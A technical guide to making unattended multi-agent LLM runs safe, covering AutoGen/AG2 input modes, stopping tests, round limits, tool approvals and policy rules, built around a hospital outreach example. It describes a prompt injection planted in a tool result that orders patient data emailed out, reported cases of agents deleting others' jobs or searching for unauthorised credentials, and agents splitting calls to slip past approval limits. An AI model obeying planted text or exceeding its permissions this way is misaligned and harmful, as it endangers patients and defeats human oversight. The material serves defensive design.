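# Controlling conversations between AI agents when no person reviews them

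## How agents converse, and where they can be checked

A multi-agent system is software in which several programs, each built around a large language model, work on a task by sending messages to one another. Developers usually build one on a framework, a library that supplies the parts all agents share and carries messages between them. AutoGen, which Microsoft Research and three universities presented in 2023, was among the earliest. Its human-input mode sets whether an agent stops to ask a person for input always, never, or only when the conversation is about to end. With the mode set to "never", a group of agents can look up records, run code and contact people while nobody reads their messages. An unattended run is one in which no person is available to read messages or answer questions. Making such a run safe requires another check in place of the human reader, and how the agents exchange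 messages determines where that check can go.

### Agents, messages and tool calls

An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose what to say or do next in response to messages. The model only produces text. The program keeps a history of everything the agent has sent and received, passes that history to the model along with a standing instruction (the system message), and acts on the model's output. Each item in the history is a message, which may come from a person, another agent, or a function that returns a result.

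A tool call is an agent's structured request to run a function that reads or changes something outside the conversation. The developer writes the function and gives the model its name and a description. In the loop that AG2, one of AutoGen's successors, runs for each agent, the model determines when to call the function, and the framework executes it and returns the result to the model. The model can therefore reach a database or a telephone network only through ordinary code, which a developer can write to reject calls.

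### A conversation that keeps itself going

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework built from "conversable agents", which can send, receive and answer messages. Each agent may use a language model, human input, a set of tools, or a mixture of these. Under an automatic-reply rule, an agent that receives a message from another agent immediately generates a reply and sends it back, unless a stopping condition holds. The first agent then replies under the same rule, so the conversation continues without a separate module directing it. To start the conversation, the developer registers the reply functions and sends an opening message.

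AutoGen comes with two ready-made agents, an assistant and a user proxy. The assistant agent uses a language model to propose solutions, often as computer code. The user-proxy agent stands in for the person. It passes on what the person types, and if the person is away or types nothing, it executes any code in the assistant's message and returns the output. If the code fails, the error message goes back to the assistant, whose default system message includes an instruction to fix the error and write the code again. The user-proxy agent then runs the new version.

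The assistant's system message tells the model to end the loop by replying "TERMINATE" when it has finished every task, so the model judges when to stop. A developer can also set a stopping condition in Python, such as a maximum number of automatic replies, which applies whatever the model writes. Neither condition checks whether the work done before the loop ended was harmless.

A conversation among three or more agents also needs a way to decide who speaks next. In AutoGen, an agent called the group-chat manager picks the next speaker and then broadcasts that speaker's reply to all the others. The developer can fix the order in advance or leave it open, according to *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for enforcing privacy rules on teams of agents. If the order is left open, the manager chooses each speaker based on the shared history, so the developer cannot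 know the sequence of events before the run. Another drawback is that broadcasting sends every message to every agent, whether or not the agent needs it for its job.

### AutoGen's successors

AutoGen released its first public preview in September 2023, and AG2 split from its code in November 2024, according to AG2's *Overview*; two of the original AutoGen researchers, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, administer AG2. Microsoft kept the AutoGen name and in January 2025 released *AutoGen v0.4*, a complete redesign around asynchronous messages. That October, Microsoft (2025) announced Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for connecting models to business software. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on April 3, 2026, with stable interfaces and a commitment to long-term support. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode. Microsoft promised it bug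 fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Microsoft's *AutoGen* page now describes the project as community managed and directs new users to Agent Framework. AG2 has also split into two lines. AG2 Classic, imported as `autogen`, keeps the conversable agent and the group chat but gets only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*. The actively developed line, imported as `ag2`, had reached version 1.3.4 by late November 2026.

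The automatic reply remains in the current AG2, although the code that introduced it is gone. A component called the Network now replaces the group chat. Agents talk over channels, and a central hub logs what they send. By default, both parties to a free-form channel still reply to every incoming message, and such a channel never closes by itself. In AG2's sample program, the developer's own code counts the messages in the log and closes the channel once there are four. Other types of channel are more restrictive. One permits a single question and a single answer, and another follows a graph of permitted transitions between agents.

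Agent Framework also took over group chat and handoffs from AutoGen. In a handoff, also called delegation, one agent passes a task or control of the conversation to another. Agent Framework adds workflows, whose steps the developer defines in advance. Microsoft recommends a workflow when the process has well-defined steps, and no agent when an ordinary function could do the job. This advice is worth applying before any of the checks below, because it leaves fewer model-chosen steps to supervise.

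### A request to the patient-outreach team

AG2's *Safeguards* contains an example called HospitalGPT, a team of three agents that contacts patients. A planner proposes a plan and coordinates the others, a data analyst looks up patient records, and an outreach administrator writes text messages. All three have their human-input mode set to "never". The example uses the classes of AG2 Classic, so developers starting on the current version would have to convert it.

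The agents have two tools. The analyst's lookup function returns the same two invented patients for any condition, each with a name, age, phone number and social security number. The administrator's function takes a patient's name and returns the wording of a text message, but doesn't send it. If the hospital replaced this second function with one that takes a phone number and a text and sends the message, a mistake would reach a real person.

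A staff member types "contact patient with diabetes for appointment reminder" and goes home. The request can be checked at five points as it passes through the team of agents.

1. Person to agent. The request enters the group chat as a message. A check here reads the person's own words, before any agent has interpreted them. It is also the cheapest moment to find out that a request is unclear, because the person is still at the keyboard.

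2. Agent to model. Before an agent can speak, its program sends the history to a language model, which often runs on another company's computers, and gets a reply. A check on the way out can remove social security numbers that the provider has no need to see. A check on the way back can inspect the reply before the program acts on it. The group-chat manager consults a model too, when it chooses who speaks next.

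3. Agent to tool. The analyst's model asks for the lookup function with the argument "diabetes", and later the administrator's model asks for the texting function. A check here has the function's name and exact arguments in front of it, and nothing has happened yet. For the text message this is the last chance, because nobody can recall it from the patient's phone.

4. Tool result to agent. The two patient records come back and enter the analyst's history. With tools that read web pages, files or email, this is where words written by strangers get in.

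5. Agent to agent. The analyst reports to the group, and the manager passes the report to everyone. The administrator needs the phone numbers. The planner does not, yet in AG2's run without checks the planner's history contained both patients' phone numbers and social security numbers. When AG2 put a check on messages from the analyst to the planner, the numbers no longer appeared in the planner's history, and the administrator still had them.

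Each time the administrator speaks, its turn goes through the same places again, from the call to the model onwards. Finally, the planner writes "TERMINATE" and the manager ends the chat. The manager looks for that word anywhere in a message, in capitals or not, so a note that a patient's treatment was "terminated" would also end the run. A separate limit of 20 rounds also applies.

AG2's *Guardrails* describes an older mechanism in AG2 Classic that inspects only what enters and leaves an individual agent. The later safeguards cover all five places from a single policy file (a policy is a written rule about which messages or actions may pass, and under what conditions). Even together, these checks don't cover what happens inside a tool. For example, the call to the texting function can be checked for its recipient and text, and the result can be checked for what the function returns, but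 if the function copies the number into an unprotected log in between, that action passes through none of the five places. Anyone who relies on these checks must therefore also trust the tools' code.

### Hostile text, misunderstandings and excess of zeal

AG2's demonstration includes an attack in which the text-writing function returns a friendly greeting to the patient, followed by an order in capitals to extract the patient data and send it to an outside email address. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. It is possible because the system message, the person's request and the tool's result all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably tell whether an order comes from the person in charge or merely appears in the material.

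In the run without checks, the planted order got into the administrator's history. AG2's printed trace does not show any agent obeying it, and none of the three has a tool for sending email. The demonstration therefore shows hostile text getting in but does not show patient data leaking. In the illustrative version, however, an agent with a working texting function can send the records to an attacker's phone.

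Much of the harm agents do involves no attacker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, draws on an internal log of misbehavior by its programming agent, Claude Code. In one case a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. The agent misunderstood the task, or at least guessed when it should have asked. In another case an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it might use. It knew what the user wanted but went beyond what the user had allowed. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior and finds it tricky to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. Misunderstanding and overeagerness can overlap, as when an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading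 an instruction, which Anthropic counts as overeager.

Both can happen in the hospital. The staff member wrote "patient", in the singular, but AG2's team prepared messages for two people. The staff member may have intended this, but no agent asked. The administrator would exceed its instructions if a patient's number were out of service and it texted a relative instead, disclosing the patient's diabetes.

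The distinction matters because the three sources leave different traces. A scanner that looks for hostile text in tool results will miss the message to the relative, since nobody planted anything. To catch it, a check has to compare the action with what the person asked for. Anthropic blocks the dangerous action whatever caused it, which covers all three sources, provided the check can determine what the person authorized. Anthropic also lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, and reported that it was not seeing this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. Cui and colleagues add that in a team of agents, an attacker may already have taken over one agent and be using it to collect data from the others, in which case a message from a fellow agent is no safer than a web page.

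### Why people run agents unattended

The most obvious reason to let agents work without asking for approval is to save people time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* argues for fewer prompts because a person cannot start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every command. *Running auto mode in production*, also from Anthropic, describes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and delivered three sets of code changes. Anthropic sells the product and chose a satisfied customer, so the example doesn't show how often such runs go badly, but it does show the appeal. This way of working was once an option for programmers, but it has become ordinary. In 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automatic check would replace routine approval prompts on most of its plans.

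People also doubt that constant approval protects them much. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which they stop paying close attention. The figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the actions may have deserved approval. Users also rejected about 7% of the prompts. Some of those refusals will have been matters of taste, but in an unattended run nobody is there to refuse actions for more serious reasons.

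## Choosing when the conversation stops for a person

In AutoGen, one parameter on each agent, `human_input_mode`, sets whether a run is supervised or unattended. AG2 Classic keeps that parameter, and the patient-outreach team uses it. AG2 removed both the parameter and the conversable agent from the current `ag2` package, where a person instead joins a channel as a separate participant or approves individual tool calls. Developers on either version still have to decide when an agent waits for a person, and what ends the conversation if it never waits.

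### Three modes and a counter

When a conversable agent in AG2 receives a message, it tries a series of functions until one of them produces a reply. The first function checks whether to stop and whether to ask a person. If it neither stops nor asks, later functions execute tool calls, run code or call the language model. AG2 fixes this order when it creates the agent, so any prompt to a person comes before the agent acts on the message.

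Two other settings affect that first function. The stopping test, `is_termination_msg`, is code that reads the incoming message and returns true if the conversation should end. The reply cap, `max_consecutive_auto_reply`, limits how many automatic replies in a row an agent gives to the same sender. The default is 100. The table below follows the source code printed in AG2's *UserProxyAgent*.

| Mode | When the agent asks a person | When a stopping message arrives | When the agent reaches its reply cap |
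|---|---|---|---|
| ALWAYS | At every message it receives | Enter or "exit" ends the chat; other text continues it | Nothing happens, because the agent ignores the cap |
| TERMINATE | Only at a stopping message or at the cap | Enter or "exit" ends the chat; other text continues it and resets the count | "exit" ends the chat; other text continues it and resets the count; Enter lets the agent reply automatically |
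| NEVER | At no time | The chat ends at once | The chat ends at once |

Under TERMINATE, pressing Enter ends the chat after a stopping message but lets it continue if the agent has only reached its cap. Pressing Enter at the cap also adds one to the count instead of resetting it, so the agent asks again at every later message until the person types something.

The cap does matter under ALWAYS in two cases. A cap of 0 switches automatic replies off, so pressing Enter sends an empty message. If the developer starts a two-agent chat with a limit on turns, the loop that counts the turns also checks a reply cap in every mode and can end the chat without prompting the person.

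A plain `ConversableAgent` starts in TERMINATE mode with code execution off. A `UserProxyAgent` starts in ALWAYS mode with no language model and code execution on, by default inside a Docker container (an isolated environment on the same computer). The mode changes the user proxy's default description, which the group-chat manager's model uses to pick a speaker. The description is of an "attentive HUMAN user" under ALWAYS and of a computer terminal under NEVER. A developer who leaves ALWAYS on overnight is therefore still describing the user proxy to the manager as an attentive person.

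A developer can also get NEVER without choosing it. If they call `run` on a single agent, AG2 creates a helper agent to execute that agent's tools and sets the helper to NEVER, unless the developer has switched user input on.

The function that waits for a person's input has no time limit of its own, so an agent in ALWAYS or TERMINATE mode that reaches a prompt overnight will wait until someone responds.

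### The guessing game

AG2 demonstrates the modes with a game in which one agent holds the number 53 and another tries to guess it. The holder's stopping test is whether a message sent to the holder contains the characters "53".

In the first version, both agents are set to NEVER. The guesser tries 50, 75, 63, 57, 54 and 52, and each time the holder answers that the guess is too high or too low. The guesser then asks whether the number is 53. This message matches the holder's test for ending the chat, so the chat ends before the holder replies, and the guesser gets no confirmation that it has won. By then the holder has sent six automatic replies, well under its default cap of 100.

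In another version, AG2 sets the holder to TERMINATE with a cap of one reply and leaves the guesser on NEVER. The holder's count then rises and falls as follows.

| Guess | Holder's count on arrival | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | The model answers, and the count rises to 1 |
| 75 | 1 | The cap applies; a person answers, and the count returns to 0 |
| 60 | 0 | The model answers, and the count rises to 1 |
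| 55 | 1 | The cap applies; a person answers, and the count returns to 0 |
| 52 | 0 | The model answers, and the count rises to 1 |
| 54 | 1 | The cap applies; a person answers, and the count returns to 0 |
| 53 | 0 | The stopping test matches, and the person lets the chat end |

AG2's printed transcript shows no prompt at the last guess, but according to the source code, the holder prompts the person once more then. The person could have continued the game by typing a reply. The person's earlier answers went to the guesser under the holder's name.

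With a cap of one, a person answers every other guess, which makes TERMINATE look like close supervision. With the default cap of 100, nobody would have been asked anything until the guesser said 53.

### What the mode leaves uncontrolled

Each agent has its own setting, which matters most for the agent that runs code and tool calls. In AutoGen's original pair, the assistant writes code and the user proxy runs it. If the user proxy is set to ALWAYS, the person sees each program before it runs. Pressing Enter runs the program, and typing a reply sends that text instead. Tool calls work the same way. If the person types a reply, the user proxy runs none of the requested calls and returns "USER INTERRUPTED" for each. If the developer instead sets the assistant to ALWAYS and the user proxy to NEVER, the person gets just as many prompts, but each one comes after the code has run.

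It is easy to misidentify which agent runs a tool, because the agent whose model requests a call may not be the one that runs it. In the hospital, a staff member could set the planner to ALWAYS and read every message before the planner answers it, while another agent ran the patient lookup and sent the text messages without prompting the staff member.

The mode also governs only replies, so a person who interrupts can stop the calls in the message on the screen but cannot undo what earlier calls did. This limitation matters most with TERMINATE, which brings the person in when a stopping condition is met, usually that the agents consider the job finished. If the hospital used TERMINATE with the illustrative texting function, the staff member's first prompt would probably come after the patients had received their texts. TERMINATE therefore gives little protection against irreversible actions.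 It suits a conversation that produces only a draft, because the person can read the result and send the agents back to work.

### Words that end a conversation

Under NEVER, and between prompts under TERMINATE, only the stopping test and the caps can end a run. Most stopping tests look for a word, which can end the run too late or too early. *Diagnosing with Insights*, a 2026 paper on agent failures, defines a termination miss as an agent continuing to act after producing its final answer, and premature termination as an agent stopping before it meets the required end conditions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists agents' failure to recognize that a task is complete at 12.4% and premature termination at 6.2%.

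AG2's default test ends the chat only if the whole message is exactly "TERMINATE". Neither "The reminders are ready. TERMINATE" nor the word followed by a full stop ends it, so the agents continue until a cap stops them. The hospital manager's looser test can end a chat too early, as with the note about a "terminated" treatment. The number game's test can make both mistakes, since "Is it above 53?" would end the game without a correct guess, and "Is it fifty-three?" would not end it even though the guess is correct.

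An instruction to say a stopping phrase can itself end the chat, because it contains the phrase. In Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents*, an agent called Joe asks another, Cathy, to tell a joke and then say "GOOD BYE". Joe checks the messages he receives for that phrase, so the chat ends correctly after Cathy's joke. If Cathy had run the same check, Joe's request would have ended the chat before she told the joke.

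AG2's *Ending a chat* advises developers to put the test for ending the chat on the agent that receives the message, because each agent checks incoming messages before replying. It is easy to put the test on the sender by mistake, as a lesson-planning example in AG2's *GroupChat* does. The example tells a teacher agent to write "DONE!" and attaches the test for "DONE!" to the same teacher. The printed run stops after that word, even though the manager receives the message and has no such test in the code shown.

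A stopping word is also unreliable because an agent writes it. The agent may say the work is complete when half of it remains, or it may copy the word from a web page prepared by an attacker. AG2's *Closing Channels* recommends that agents in the current version end a conversation by calling a tool instead. The log records the call and its reason, and a stray or quoted word cannot end the conversation. AG2 also argues that a tool call resists prompt injection. It helps when an agent merely repeats a planted word, but an agent that obeys planted instructions can also call the tool.

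If the model fails to stop, something else has to end the conversation. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat model calls or tool calls without an effective limit. Their program reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Those projects are under 1% of the total, but this is a minimum because the program detects only loops that are visible in the code, not agents that keep talking without making progress.

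One confirmed loop calls a model again each time the model asks for a web search, and adds the request to the history before the next call. The loop exits when the model stops asking. Hou and colleagues do not count this as a firm limit, since the model's output controls the exit. The checker for agent configurations in *$\lambda_A$* (2026) is more lenient. It flags a group chat as unbounded only if the chat has no turn limit, no round limit and no stopping test, so a chat that only tests for a particular word would pass. The stricter standard is better for an unattended run, because a word test works only if a model writes the word, and only a limit that ordinary code enforces can support a guarantee that the conversation ends.

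### Replies, turns and rounds

AG2 Classic offers three such limits. The reply cap limits one agent's consecutive automatic replies to one sender, `max_turns` limits round trips between two agents, and `max_round` limits speaking turns in a group chat, including the opening message.

The same number therefore allows conversations of different lengths, depending on which limit it sets. Under AG2's counting rules, a round limit of 5 allows five messages and a turn limit of 5 allows ten. A reply cap of 5 on the agent that opens a two-agent chat allows twelve if both agents are in NEVER mode: the opening message, five automatic replies, and six messages from the other agent. The opening agent checks its cap only when it is next due to reply, so the other agent always sends the last message.

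The reply cap is also the easiest of the three to reset. The count returns to zero when a person types a reply or a new chat starts, so a program that opens a new chat for each patient restarts the count each time. A turn limit ends the chat without prompting a person for input, even under ALWAYS or TERMINATE.

A group chat relies mainly on its round limit to stop, because the manager's own reply cap defaults to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, according to AG2, which is no limit in practice. According to AG2's *run_group_chat*, the function that starts a group chat sets a limit of 20 rounds by default.

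In the current version, a developer can write a similar limit into a workflow, and AG2's example uses 20 turns. Every channel also has a time limit, after which the hub closes it. AG2 advises against relying on the time limit as the main way to stop, and describes it as a safety net for runaway conversations. Closing a channel doesn't interrupt a model call already in progress. The hub rejects the resulting message, but any tool the agent used while composing it has already had its effect.

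### What 20 rounds allow in the hospital

The staff member's request counts as the first of the 20 rounds, which leaves at most 19 turns for the planner, the analyst and the administrator. This limit applies whatever the models write.

The round limit does not restrict how much happens in a turn. When a message contains tool calls, the executing agent in AG2 runs all of them, one after another, and the code sets no maximum. Suppose the lookup function returned 500 patients instead of two. The administrator could request 500 texts in one message, and the executing agent would send them all in one reply, with most of the 20 rounds still unused. An agent's reply can also consist of an entire nested chat with other agents, and the outer limit does not count the messages in that chat.

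Cost grows faster than the number of rounds because each speaker's model reads the history again. If every speaker after the first consults a model, the second reads one earlier message and the twentieth reads 19, for a total of 190 message readings over 20 rounds. With a limit of 10 rounds, the total would be 45. The manager's model also reads the history each time it chooses a speaker. The round limit doesn't restrict message length, so a lookup that returned thousands of records would make every later turn more expensive.

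The limit is also unrelated to how serious an action is. In the first few rounds, the team could send a text to the wrong number and disclose a patient's diabetes. A limit can even create problems by stopping a run after the first patient has received a reminder but before the second has. If the staff member simply restarts the job the next morning, the first patient gets two reminders.

### Setting the mode and caps for each agent

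A developer can choose the settings in this order. The hospital details are illustrations.

1. **Find the agent that executes each tool and each piece of code.** Write down what it can change outside the conversation. In the hospital, the texting function matters more than the lookup function when the question is what nobody can undo, although the lookup exposes private data.

2. **Decide whether a person will really be at the keyboard.** If so, put the executing agents in ALWAYS, and tell the person that Enter means "go ahead". Agents that only write text can usually stay in NEVER, since extra prompts there would take up the person's attention without stopping any action. TERMINATE is reasonable for an agent that only drafts, if someone is available to read the draft.

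3. **If nobody will be there, use NEVER for every agent.** The other modes would leave the run waiting at its first prompt. NEVER adds no protection, however, so the developer should leave out any tool that is unacceptable without a person, or put another check in front of it. The hospital's night run could prepare the wording of the reminders and have no tool for sending them.

4. **Choose a stopping signal and try to break it.** A dedicated tool call is better than a word where the framework supports it. If a word has to do, put the test on the receiving agent, and try it on messages that contain the word by accident, on messages that add punctuation, and on the request itself.

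5. **Count the turns in a normal run and set the round limit slightly above that.** A hospital run might take nine: the request, the plan, the lookup request, the lookup, the analyst's report, the request for texts, the sending, the administrator's report and the planner's closing message. A limit of 12 leaves room to repeat a failed tool call, while the default of 20 allows more than twice the expected work. Set reply caps on individual agents as well, but don't rely on them to limit the whole group.

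6. **Limit separately whatever the rounds don't count.** The texting function itself can refuse to send more than, say, ten messages a day. Keeping that count outside the conversation means a new chat can't reset it. Spending and running time need their own limits too.

7. **Record why each run ended.** AG2 Classic reports whether a stopping message or a limit ended the chat, and the current version stores a reason with each closed channel. Treat a run that hit a limit as unfinished, and check which actions it completed before starting it again.

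## Requiring approval for single actions when nobody may answer

A human-input mode controls replies, so ALWAYS prompts a person for a polite remark just as it does for a text message to a patient. Current frameworks can attach the prompt to a tool instead. In AG2's `ag2` package and in Microsoft Agent Framework, a developer marks a function as needing approval, and the framework holds each call to it until a person agrees. The hospital's planner and analyst could then exchange messages all night without a prompt, but a person would have to approve each call to the texting function.

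The approval requirement is attached to the tool, so it applies to every agent that has the tool, according to *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*. Developers no longer have to work out which agent executes the call. The model has no information about which tools need approval and requests them all the same way. Developers have to remember to mark each function that needs approval, because both frameworks run unmarked functions without asking. If the hospital later added a second texting function and left it unmarked, the agents could use it without approval.

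### The prompt and the answer "always"

In the current AG2, developers mark a tool as needing approval with `approval_required()`, which AG2's *Approval Required* suggests for irreversible, expensive or sensitive actions. They also give the agent a `hitl_hook` (for "human in the loop"), a function that asks a person a question and returns the answer. When the model requests the tool, AG2 pauses before running it and shows the person the tool's name and arguments, followed by "Y/N?".

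The replies "y", "yes", "1" and "always" approve the call, and any other reply refuses it. Pressing Enter by accident therefore refuses the call, unlike in AG2 Classic's ALWAYS mode. After a refusal, the model receives a message saying that the user denied the call, and the turn continues. The model can then change its plan, ask for something else, or request the same call again.

"Always" approves the current call and every later call of the same tool in that agent's conversation. If the staff member typed it for one patient's reminder, the administrator could then send any text to any number without further approval. The approval also persists after a restart if the application saves the conversation's variables, so an "always" typed by someone supervising in the afternoon may still apply that night. AG2 offers this answer by default. Setting `allow_always` to false removes it, which is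 safer for the texting function.

AG2 ties an "always" answer to the tool's code as well as its name, so a different tool with the same name still causes a prompt. An agent working on a delegated sub-task also has to ask again, and an "always" given there doesn't carry over to the agent that delegated the work. This is sensible, because a person who trusts one agent with a tool hasn't seen how another agent, possibly under different instructions, will use it.

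Remote agents could create a similar problem, because some of the protocols that connect them to AG2 also synchronize the conversation's variables. AG2 stores the "always" answer under a reserved name and removes such entries from the data it sends and receives, so a remote caller cannot send a ready-made approval or read what the person approved. Microsoft's November 2026 release notes, copied in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list a fix that similarly isolates approval state when one agent serves as another agent's tool.

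### What AG2 does without an answer

AG2's *Human in the Loop* describes three ways a question can go unanswered: the developer supplied no hook, the hook failed, or nobody replied before a deadline. In each case AG2 ends the turn without running the tool. A system "fails closed" when it refuses an action because it cannot complete a check.

AG2 handles ordinary tool errors differently, by giving the error to the model, which decides what to do next. If AG2 reported a missing approval this way, the model might try to do the same thing another way, such as by calling a different function that also contacts patients. If a delegated sub-task needs an approval that nobody can give, the delegating agent's turn ends too.

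AG2 sets no deadline by default, so a run whose hook reads from the keyboard waits indefinitely for an answer. The developer can set a deadline with `timeout`, for example 120 seconds. A "y" that arrives after the deadline does not let the tool run. A run with no hook ends as soon as it needs an answer, unless the agent is connected to a user interface through the AG-UI protocol. In that case, AG2 sends the question to the connected client and pauses the turn until the client answers.

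The `timeout` parameter used to have no effect. Its default was 30 seconds, but AG2 started the clock only after the hook had returned. A developer who relied on the setting could have found an unanswered request still waiting the next morning. When AG2 fixed the fault, it also removed the default limit so that existing programs would not start failing when a person took longer than 30 seconds to read a prompt.

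Reading the configuration would not have revealed the fault. A better test is to give the agent a hook that never returns, set a timeout of a few seconds, and check that the turn ends and that the tool has not run.

Ending the turn also doesn't undo everything. A model can request several tools at once, and AG2 stops the others when one approval fails. However, it can't stop a synchronous function that is already running, because the function runs in a thread that AG2 can't cancel. AG2 discards the result, but the side effect still happens. If the administrator requested a text message and a change to the appointment calendar together, the calendar could change even though nobody approved the text. The developer can avoid this by requiring approval for the calendar change too, or reduce the risk by writing the function so that AG2 can cancel it.

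The conversation remains usable afterwards. AG2 adds a placeholder result for the abandoned call, so when someone resumes the conversation the next day, the model's input shows that the call did not finish.

### Pending requests in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that when a run in Microsoft Agent Framework needs approval, it ends early instead of waiting and returns a request containing the function's name and arguments. The application shows the request to a person, collects the answer and starts a new run with it. If the person approves, the framework executes the function; otherwise, the model receives the rejection and continues. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also holds back a call that nobody has approved or rejected and records it as an approval item.

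If nobody answers a request, it stays pending and the function does not run. This exchange has no deadline, so the application must set one. *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals* recommends treating an expired request as a rejection. It also warns that the application must save the conversation in durable storage, because a restart destroys a run held only in memory.

The easiest way to defeat the approval requirement is to copy Microsoft's sample loop unchanged. The loop sets the person's answer to `True`, with a comment telling the developer to replace it with real input. If the developer doesn't, the loop approves every call without waiting, so an unattended run would appear to work perfectly. *Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026), a guide for developers using Agent Framework, warns that such failures are silent. It advises checking that an approved tool runs exactly once, that a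 rejected tool never runs, and that later turns do not run either of them again.

Developers can also reduce the number of prompts. Microsoft's *Agent Harness* (2026) describes a ready-made setup in which a person can approve a tool for the rest of the session, either with any arguments or only with exactly the same ones. Neither option fits the hospital well. Approving any arguments would let the agents send any text to any patient. Approving exact arguments saves no prompts when each patient's message is different, and it would let the agents send the same reminder twice.

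### Autonomous mode in handoffs

A workflow can also wait for a person when no tool needs approval. In Agent Framework's handoff orchestration, the workflow normally pauses for the user's next message when an agent answers the user instead of handing off to another agent.

Autonomous mode removes this pause. When an agent does not hand off, the workflow sends it a default reply: "User did not respond. Continue assisting autonomously." Microsoft labels the mode experimental, and developers have to switch it on, either for all agents or only some. They can also change the wording of the reply and set a separate turn limit for each agent, after which that agent needs human input again. According to Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), the .NET version of the framework has no direct equivalent to this Python feature, but developers can get similar behavior by having specialists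 hand control back to the starting agent.

Microsoft's guide gives three turns as an example limit but states no default. In the bug report *Python*, BharathRajR, a user of the framework, asks whether the limit should be 50. A developer should set the number for every agent in the mode. The same report describes an autonomous handoff that started the next stage of a larger workflow several times, apparently because each output from the handoff triggered that stage. If the next stage sent the reminders, patients could receive duplicates.

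The default reply is also a poor answer to a real question. If the hospital's planner asked whether the staff member meant one patient or all of them, autonomous mode would tell it to carry on, and the planner would have to guess. A better reply for an unattended run would tell the agent to choose the narrower reading, or to write down the question and stop. Tool approvals are a separate kind of request in handoff workflows, so the developer should also test that a tool marked for approval still pauses when autonomous mode is on.

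### One call to text 400 patients

Suppose the hospital's texting function accepts a list of recipients. At 11 p.m. the administrator requests a single call that would text 400 patients with diabetes. The function needs approval, but the staff member has gone home. The developer can choose among four ways to handle the lack of an answer.

| Response | The 400 texts | The rest of the job | Best suited to |
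|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | None go out | Stops | Irreversible actions that later steps depend on |
| Refuse and continue | None go out | Continues without them | Reversible actions, and irreversible ones with no unguarded alternative |
| Queue the action | All go out if a person approves later | Waits for the answer | Irreversible actions that can wait |
| Let an automatic check decide | All or none go out at once | Continues | Reversible actions, and irreversible ones within narrow limits |

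AG2 ends the run if the developer supplies no hook or sets a deadline. This is the simplest response to get right, because the model has no further turn in which to work around the obstacle. But it leaves work unfinished. If the team was also supposed to draft letters for another clinic, that task stops too, so separate jobs should have separate runs.

To refuse and continue, the developer writes a hook that answers "n" when it cannot reach anyone. The administrator could then save the wording and report that the texts did not go out. It could also try to send 400 single messages through another function, so every tool with the same effect needs the same approval. AG2's default refusal message says the user denied the call, although nobody saw it. A more accurate message would say that nobody was available and that the agent should neither retry nor use another tool. Microsoft's samples now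 include do-not-retry reasons, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, because models may otherwise keep requesting a call that a user has rejected. A limit on refusals also helps. Claude Code, for example, stops after repeated denials.

Queueing a request keeps the decision with a person. Agent Framework can save a handoff workflow to disk, shut down, and restore the pending request hours or days later. Cloudflare's example expense workflow waits up to seven days for an answer. *Handoff Orchestration* (2026) describes a travel service in which an agent refers a stranded passenger's case to a human operator. The operator sees why the case needs a decision, the recent conversation, and the agent's recommendation. The application keeps the operator's answer outside the agents' conversation, so a model can recommend asking a person but cannot produce the approval itself.

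In the hospital, the saved request would hold the recipients and wording from 11 p.m. A patient may have canceled by morning, so the function should check the appointments again before sending. A staff member may approve a list of 400 phone numbers without checking it, so the approval screen should show the number of recipients, the exact wording and any unusual entries. It should also show the staff member's original request beside the arguments, because the model produced the arguments and they may not match what the staff member asked for.

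An automatic check can be ordinary code. Microsoft's harness lets developers write rules that approve certain calls, and its example approves simulated share trades worth less than $1,000. If no rule approves a call, the person gets the usual prompt. The hospital's rule could approve messages to up to ten recipients if each has an appointment the next day and the wording matches a template. The call for 400 recipients would fail this rule, so the developer would need one of the other responses as a fallback.

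Agents can easily get around such a rule if it applies to each call separately. Forty calls with ten recipients each would all pass, and so would eleven trades of $999 under the $1,000 rule. The rule needs a running total that the agents cannot reset. A language model can also act as the check. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, the company's automatic check caught more dangerous actions than developers clicking through prompts. That result supports using an automatic check where people would otherwise approve out of habit, but a wrong text still can't be undone.

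For the 400 texts, queueing is the best choice if the reminders can wait. The application should refuse the call if nobody has approved it by a set expiry time, which has to be early enough for a reminder to be useful. If the appointments start at 8 a.m. and the staff member arrives at 9, queueing can stop a bad message, but any approved reminder will be late, so the hospital should run the job earlier in the day or keep someone on call.

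## Placing rules around messages and tool calls

An automatic rule can replace a human reviewer only if code applies it before a message or action goes through. This code, called a policy wrapper, surrounds an agent, a channel between agents or a tool. It checks each message or call against a written policy, then passes, changes or refuses it. To check a message, the wrapper usually has to search free text for something forbidden. Tool calls are easier to check, because each has a function name and separate arguments that ordinary code can compare with a database.

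### AG2's policy for the hospital

Each rule in AG2's policy file has a sender, a receiver, a detection method and an action. The detection method is either a regular expression, which matches a pattern of characters, or a question to a language model. The action can be to block, mask or warn. Blocking replaces the whole text with a fixed notice, masking removes only the forbidden parts, and warning reports the problem but lets the text through. The policy for the patient-outreach team has two rules.

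| | Patient data | Hostile tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Data analyst | Texting function |
| Receiver | Planner | Outreach administrator |
| Detection | Pattern for phone and social security numbers | Language model looking for planted commands |
| Action | Mask | Block |

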